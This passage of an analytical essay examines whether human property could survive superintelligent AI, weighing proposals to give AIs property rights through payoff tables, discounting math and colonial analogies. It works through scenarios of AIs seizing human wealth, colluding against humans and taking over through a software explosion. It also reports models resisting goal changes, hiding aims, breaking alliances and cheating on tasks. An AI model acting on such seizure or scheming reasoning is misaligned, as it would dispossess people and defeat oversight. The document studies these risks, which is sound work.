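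In a debate on LessWrong in January 2026, other skeptics pointed out that a property title is an entry in a government database, and that governments already ignore such entries when it suits them. A superintelligence might not have to break the law, because it could persuade owners to sign their property away. Several AIs might respect each other's property but leave people out of the agreement, just as people leave dogs out of their contracts. Even an AI that cared about people might redistribute their wealth, since it would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution that existed when it came to power.

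Scott Alexander replied that human property might survive if AI companies succeed in training their models to follow a written specification, as they are already trying to do. The specification tells a model to serve its users well and obey the law. A chief executive who wanted to rewrite it to support a coup would have to get past the company's safety staff, its shareholders and the government. If models still followed the specification when they became superintelligent, today's government and economy could develop gradually into new ones, and money could keep its value. Alexander presented this as one possibility among several, and accepted that people would own nothing if the AI had goals of its own.

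Other participants answered that models already cheat on programming tasks despite their specifications, and that companies wrote those specifications for chatbots, not for a superintelligence. They also noted that ordinary shareholders have no say over what a specification contains. Even a model that followed its specification perfectly would carry out a seizure that the law allowed, as would any law-following AI.

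### An argument from the AIs' own interests

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, looks for a protection that would work even if AIs did not care about people. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He would give property rights to AIs that keep roughly the same goals from one situation to the next, which he did not think was true of the models available when he wrote. These AIs could refuse work, demand wages, make contracts, and own land, stocks or bonds. People could own anything except the AIs. His argument has five premises:

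1. AIs that own property need other AIs to respect it.
2. If AIs took everything that humans own, each AI would have reason to think that its own property might be next.
3. Owners who expect to lose their property work and invest less, which would also hurt the AIs that did the taking.
4. These losses would be greater than the value of what humans own.
5. AIs have no better rule to adopt instead, such as property for AIs only.

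If all five are true, AIs would leave human owners alone even if people did no work. This is a form of Hume's convention account. In the seizure condition, it would raise m, the value of honoring claims for reasons other than the owners' strength or usefulness.

Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. He thinks they refrain mainly because seizing Alaskans' property would make everyone else's insecure. He also points to Russia after 1918, where the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops. According to Assadi's figures, recorded by the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, industrial output then fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent, and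 the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 percent.

Neither example shows that taking property from idle owners would frighten anyone else. Alaskans work, vote and have relatives in other states. The Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the economy needed, and did so during a civil war that would have reduced output anyway.

Assadi's second argument concerns the companies that build AI. An AI rebellion would endanger everyone, so a company that risks causing one would bear only part of the harm. If AIs could keep their wages, a company could recover its spending on training only by building AIs that chose to pay it back. It would then profit directly from giving its AIs the right values.

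Filan objected that companies might stop building AI if it could leave and keep its earnings. Assadi accepted that his rule would in effect pause AI development if AI proved hard to align with the intended values. As a compromise, he suggested giving the developer a fixed share of each AI's income. Filan also asked why AI property rights would be needed if companies could train AIs to hand over their wages, since companies could presumably train them to respect human property too. Assadi expects the first AIs to be easy to align but their successors to drift from the intended values over many generations, and he wants property law to be in place when that happens.

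### Versions that depend on trade

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He wrote that while robots are roughly as capable as people, people should want them as trading partners and should care more about whether they obey the law than about what they value. Once robots are vastly more capable, he argued, people will be like retirees choosing a country to live in, who need the locals to respect their property but not to value their skills. Hanson thought people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" if robots used the same law among themselves as they used with people. His companion essay *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that humans have already learned to live with very different strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties.

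The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein base their version on continuing trade. Their article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) begins with a game between humans and AIs that have no legal rights. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Attacks by humans include shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

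| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore the humans | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Both sides would do better if neither attacked than if both did. But an AI gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever it expects humans to do. If it expects an attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. If it expects peace, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack. A treaty would not help, because if one side broke it and won, nobody would be left to sue and no court would be left to hear the case.

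A right not to be deleted might not help either. It could give AIs a reason to obey if it raised their payoff from obedience above 1,000 and still left humans with more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. Meeting both conditions takes a total of more than 4,000, so it is possible when a successful attack is worth 5,000 but not when it is worth only 3,999.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage it. A court could then enforce a contract to exchange a vaccine formula for computing time. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3 and leaves both able to trade again. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking at the start.

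The model leaves out discounting, and Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is true only if both sides are very patient. With a discount factor of d per trade, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, that means neither side can discount the future by more than about 20 percent a year. An AI that could invest what it seized at a return of 30 percent a year would value endless daily trades at only about 4,200, so it would do better to attack unless the trades grew more valuable over time.

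Trade also does not remove the danger of war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that if either side expects an attack, it should still attack first. The table shows how confident each side must be that the other will choose trade.

| Value of long-run trade to each side | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

They hope that legal rights would provide some of this confidence, because granting them would show that humans intended to trade.

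Salib and Goldstein's version offers owners no lasting protection under full automation, because it depends on people continuing to have something to sell. They accept that AIs may eventually do every job better than people, but think AIs might still hire people for some of them. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour still saves money by paying an accountant $300. In the same way, an AI short of chips might hire people to maintain its servers and save its computing time for harder work. But if energy were scarce, people would be using up the resource the AI needed most, and Salib and Goldstein write that it would do better to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". AIs might also trade for resources that people own, but only until the AIs had bought them.

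In the first essay of the 2026 series *Classical Liberal AGI*, Patel assumes that AIs will outcompete people at everything but points out that people start with an advantage. They own the chips, factories and power contracts, and early AIs will still need people for physical work. Patel argues that AI companies could build their own civilization in the desert, but would grow faster by leasing what people already have. AIs that broke away would therefore fall behind those that stayed within the law, as long as the law was not too burdensome.

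Patel compares AIs to American workers, who give up roughly 20 percent of a six-figure income to support the elderly. Workers pay because emigrating or becoming an outlaw would be worse, although they might leave if the rate were 99 percent. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because workers expect to grow old themselves and AIs will never become human. The advantage of staying would also shrink as AIs bought or built their own factories.

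| Version | Why AIs would respect human claims | Whether human labor must stay useful |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | They use the same law among themselves | Only in the early period |
| Salib and Goldstein | Trade is worth more than war | Yes |
| Patel | Leaving the existing economy would cost too much | Only in the early period |
| Assadi | Each AI could be the next to lose its property | No |

### If only humans lose their property

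Premise 2 is the most doubtful part of Assadi's argument. AIs could easily adopt a rule that takes property only from humans, just as American law kept settlers' deeds secure while the government took Native land. Mowshowitz expects AIs to adopt such a rule eventually if people don't lose their wealth quickly enough in other ways.

Assadi answers that AIs will become obsolete too. He imagines three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in order of increasing ability. The A systems still do useful work when people no longer can, but one day they too will be living on their savings. If the B and C systems have already taken people's property because people were useless, the A systems can expect the same treatment, so they have a reason to object while they are still needed. They could strike, and the strike might cost the strongest AIs more than the humans' property was worth.

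Filan replied that if there were a strike, the strongest AIs might destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck those computers first. He also expected an advanced economy to keep needing small, cheap AIs for simple jobs.

The more humans own, the greater the risk of losing their own property later must be to deter AIs from seizing human wealth. Suppose humans own a fraction s of all wealth, and AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Every AI's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − s). If the seizure also creates a probability q that an AI will later lose everything, its expected wealth is multiplied by (1 − q)/(1 − s), so the seizure is worthwhile whenever q is smaller than s. A risk slightly above 1 percent would deter AIs if humans owned 1 percent of all wealth, but the risk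 would have to exceed 50 percent if humans owned half.

By this calculation, Assadi's mechanism would protect people best after they had come to own only a small share of the world's property, and least early on, when they still owned most of it and had to rely on the bargaining power that Patel describes. Even a 1 percent chance may be too high an estimate, because an obsolete AI would have little reason to worry if other AIs took property explicitly from humans and not from useless owners in general.

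Assadi also responds that AIs might never unite against humans. Most ways of dividing the world into two sides do not lead to war, and future conflicts might instead be between mixed groups of humans and AIs. He thinks denying AIs all rights would encourage the division people should fear most, the one between humans and AIs. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in the massacre of free people, as in Haiti in 1804.

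### AIs that no longer need a convention

Property rights are useful partly because owners cannot fully trust each other. If AIs could make perfectly reliable promises, they could agree to divide up human property and never take each other's, so no AI would need to worry that this set a precedent for taking its own property.

Assadi doubts that AIs will ever trust each other so completely. Even rational bargainers fail to agree when they have private information or cannot bind themselves to keep a promise later. Some people expect AIs to solve this by showing each other their code, but neural networks are too hard to interpret for that to reveal everything an AI might do. AIs might also build a "treaty bot", another AI that enforces their agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it. Some AIs would probably coordinate worse than others, and those AIs would have the same reason as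 the A systems to oppose taking property from the weak.

This answer is weaker when many AIs are copies of one model. Salib and Goldstein note that copies with identical goals could act as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate. A few companies might supply nearly all the AIs, so an agreement to take human property might need only a few parties. The agreement would also be simple, because everyone could tell which owners were human. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to copy themselves without oversight, to improve their own abilities or to keep their activities private, which would make such agreements harder to reach in secret.

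Filan raised a related worry by pointing out that people take land from animals and kill them for food without fearing that this will teach anyone to do the same to people. Assadi thinks this is mainly because people cannot communicate with animals. He cites the researcher Katja Grace's suggestion that ants could clean the insides of pipes if people could explain the job and the pay. People can understand a trade, so AIs could trade with them even if AIs also had arrangements too complex for people to follow. Assadi compares this to Amazon, which does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach even though he could not understand how Amazon works.

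But if Amazon robbed the ice cream seller, he could complain to the police, who are stronger than Amazon and do not work for it. People who owned property among AIs would be equally safe only if an AI enforcer were willing to act against other AIs on their behalf.

### Taking part of what people own

AIs could reach a settlement with humans instead of taking everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that each side is equally likely to win and that destroys 20 percent of all resources. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives them more than that. But by the same reasoning, a much stronger side could demand nearly everything. If AIs had a 95 percent chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1 percent of resources, they could expect 94 percent from fighting, and humans could keep at most about 6 percent in a settlement.

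Assadi largely accepts this. He thinks wars and revolutions will still happen, and that some people will lose property in them. He even calls Thomas Jefferson's plan for Native Americans economically rational, though not necessarily just. Jefferson wanted to pressure tribes into selling most of their land in return for tools and training in modern farming. Assadi believes the later policy of removal was irrational because it taught other tribes never to trust the United States.

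Assadi's main reply is that AIs with property rights would have little reason to start a war. They would earn more than people and invest the money, and so end up with most of the world's property without fighting for it. He expects war to become more likely if people deny them this, and he thinks people might then end up like the Cherokee, with less than they were promised.

Assadi also argues that conquerors have seldom taken everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. But these families were useful to the conquerors. As he says himself, the Spanish found Mexico easier to run with the help of a dynasty that people already obeyed. An economy of machines would not need human nobles for this.

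Filan suggested that seizures could spread even if they were irrational. Suppose each AI independently has a 0.5 percent chance of taking some human property, and the first seizure makes others less reluctant. The chance that at least one AI takes property is 39 percent with 100 AIs and 99 percent with 1,000. Assadi hopes that AIs would police each other to protect the whole system, and says the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land in the same way.

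### The Tasmanians

Assadi knows of one case in which seizing everything may have been rational for the stronger side, the British colonization of Tasmania. About 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia. Its small population gradually lost many of its technologies, including good canoes and possibly the ability to light fires, though scholars dispute this. After British settlers arrived in 1803, they and the Tasmanians fought over land and livestock. By the 1830s few Tasmanians were left, and the colonial government moved them to Flinders Island, where most of them died. Descendants of Tasmanian women and seal hunters survive today.

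Assadi thinks the British settlers could treat the Tasmanians this way because their technology was far more advanced and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. He also says the settlers could not have negotiated, because the Tasmanians had no government. He expects AI to be different because it will develop gradually. He argues that by the time AIs are as far ahead of people as the British were of the Tasmanians, people and AIs will have been trading with, hiring and suing each other for decades.

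The claim about negotiation is doubtful. In 1846 Tasmanians exiled on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had given up their country under an agreement with the colony's governor and had kept their side of it. They had no way to make the British keep the promises made to them. A shared legal system is not enough either, since the Cherokee lost their land after winning in the Supreme Court.

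Assadi concedes that his proposal would fail if a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, quickly overtook the whole economy. This could happen in a software explosion, in which AI improves its own software at an accelerating rate. In a model he cites, the result depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Assadi estimates a roughly 50 percent chance that r has recently been above 1. But recent progress has also relied on more chips and data, neither of which could grow fast enough during a software explosion, so he estimates the chance of one at 5 to 10 percent.

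### AIs as the main owners

Even if nobody takes their property, people might end up owning almost nothing compared with AIs. Suppose AIs start with 1 percent of all wealth and save like the saver in Trammell and Patel's forecast, while people save like the spender. This difference in saving alone would give AIs half of all wealth after about 46 years and 99 percent after about 93. AIs' wages would speed this up, since people would no longer earn any.

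In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked Salib and Goldstein whether this was inevitable. They replied that it depended partly on whether people kept an advantage in producing something. They also mentioned "cost disease", the tendency of spending to shift toward work that machines have not made cheaper. Neither factor would help people much under full automation.

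People with a tiny share of a vast economy could still live very well, and by the calculation above they would be less tempting to rob. But AIs could use their wealth to buy weapons or gain influence over the officials who enforce human claims. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs keep their rights only if they did not use their wealth to become more dangerous to people. Enforcing that condition would require an institution strong enough to punish the world's richest owners. The law could also deny AIs the vote, as it does foreign companies. But Britain's landowners lost a great deal by legal means once they had no veto over taxes, so AIs might press for political rights to protect their property. They could then vote to tax or abolish human property.

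### Evidence from AI behavior

Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are guesses with very little evidence to check them against.

Some evidence suggests that a financial stake can make people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomized trial in which Israelis who received the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a study finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. But a war could hurt all these people, and it might not hurt a sufficiently powerful AI.

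The AI experiments that Salib and Goldstein cite were about scheming, not property. In some, models resisted attempts to change their goals or hid what they were trying to do. Meta's CICERO, an AI built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, formed alliances with human players and then broke them. These results suggest that AIs may respond to incentives, as all the proposals require, but may also break a promise when doing so benefits them.

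A more useful experiment would let AI agents earn and invest over many rounds alongside weaker owners who produce nothing and cannot fight back. Researchers could allow the strongest agents to take the weak owners' assets, then measure whether the other agents invested less or refused to work. They would need to compare the agents' reactions when the victims were humans and when they were outdated AIs. If agents reacted only when the victims were AIs, that would be strong evidence against premise 2. Running the experiment with copies of one model and again with models from rival companies would also show how easily AIs could agree to rob only humans.

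Neither Assadi nor Salib and Goldstein report an experiment like this. The results of one would be hard to interpret, because models learn from human writing and might respect property in a game only because people usually write that property should be respected. They might also behave well because of signs that they were being tested, or because people could still shut them down.
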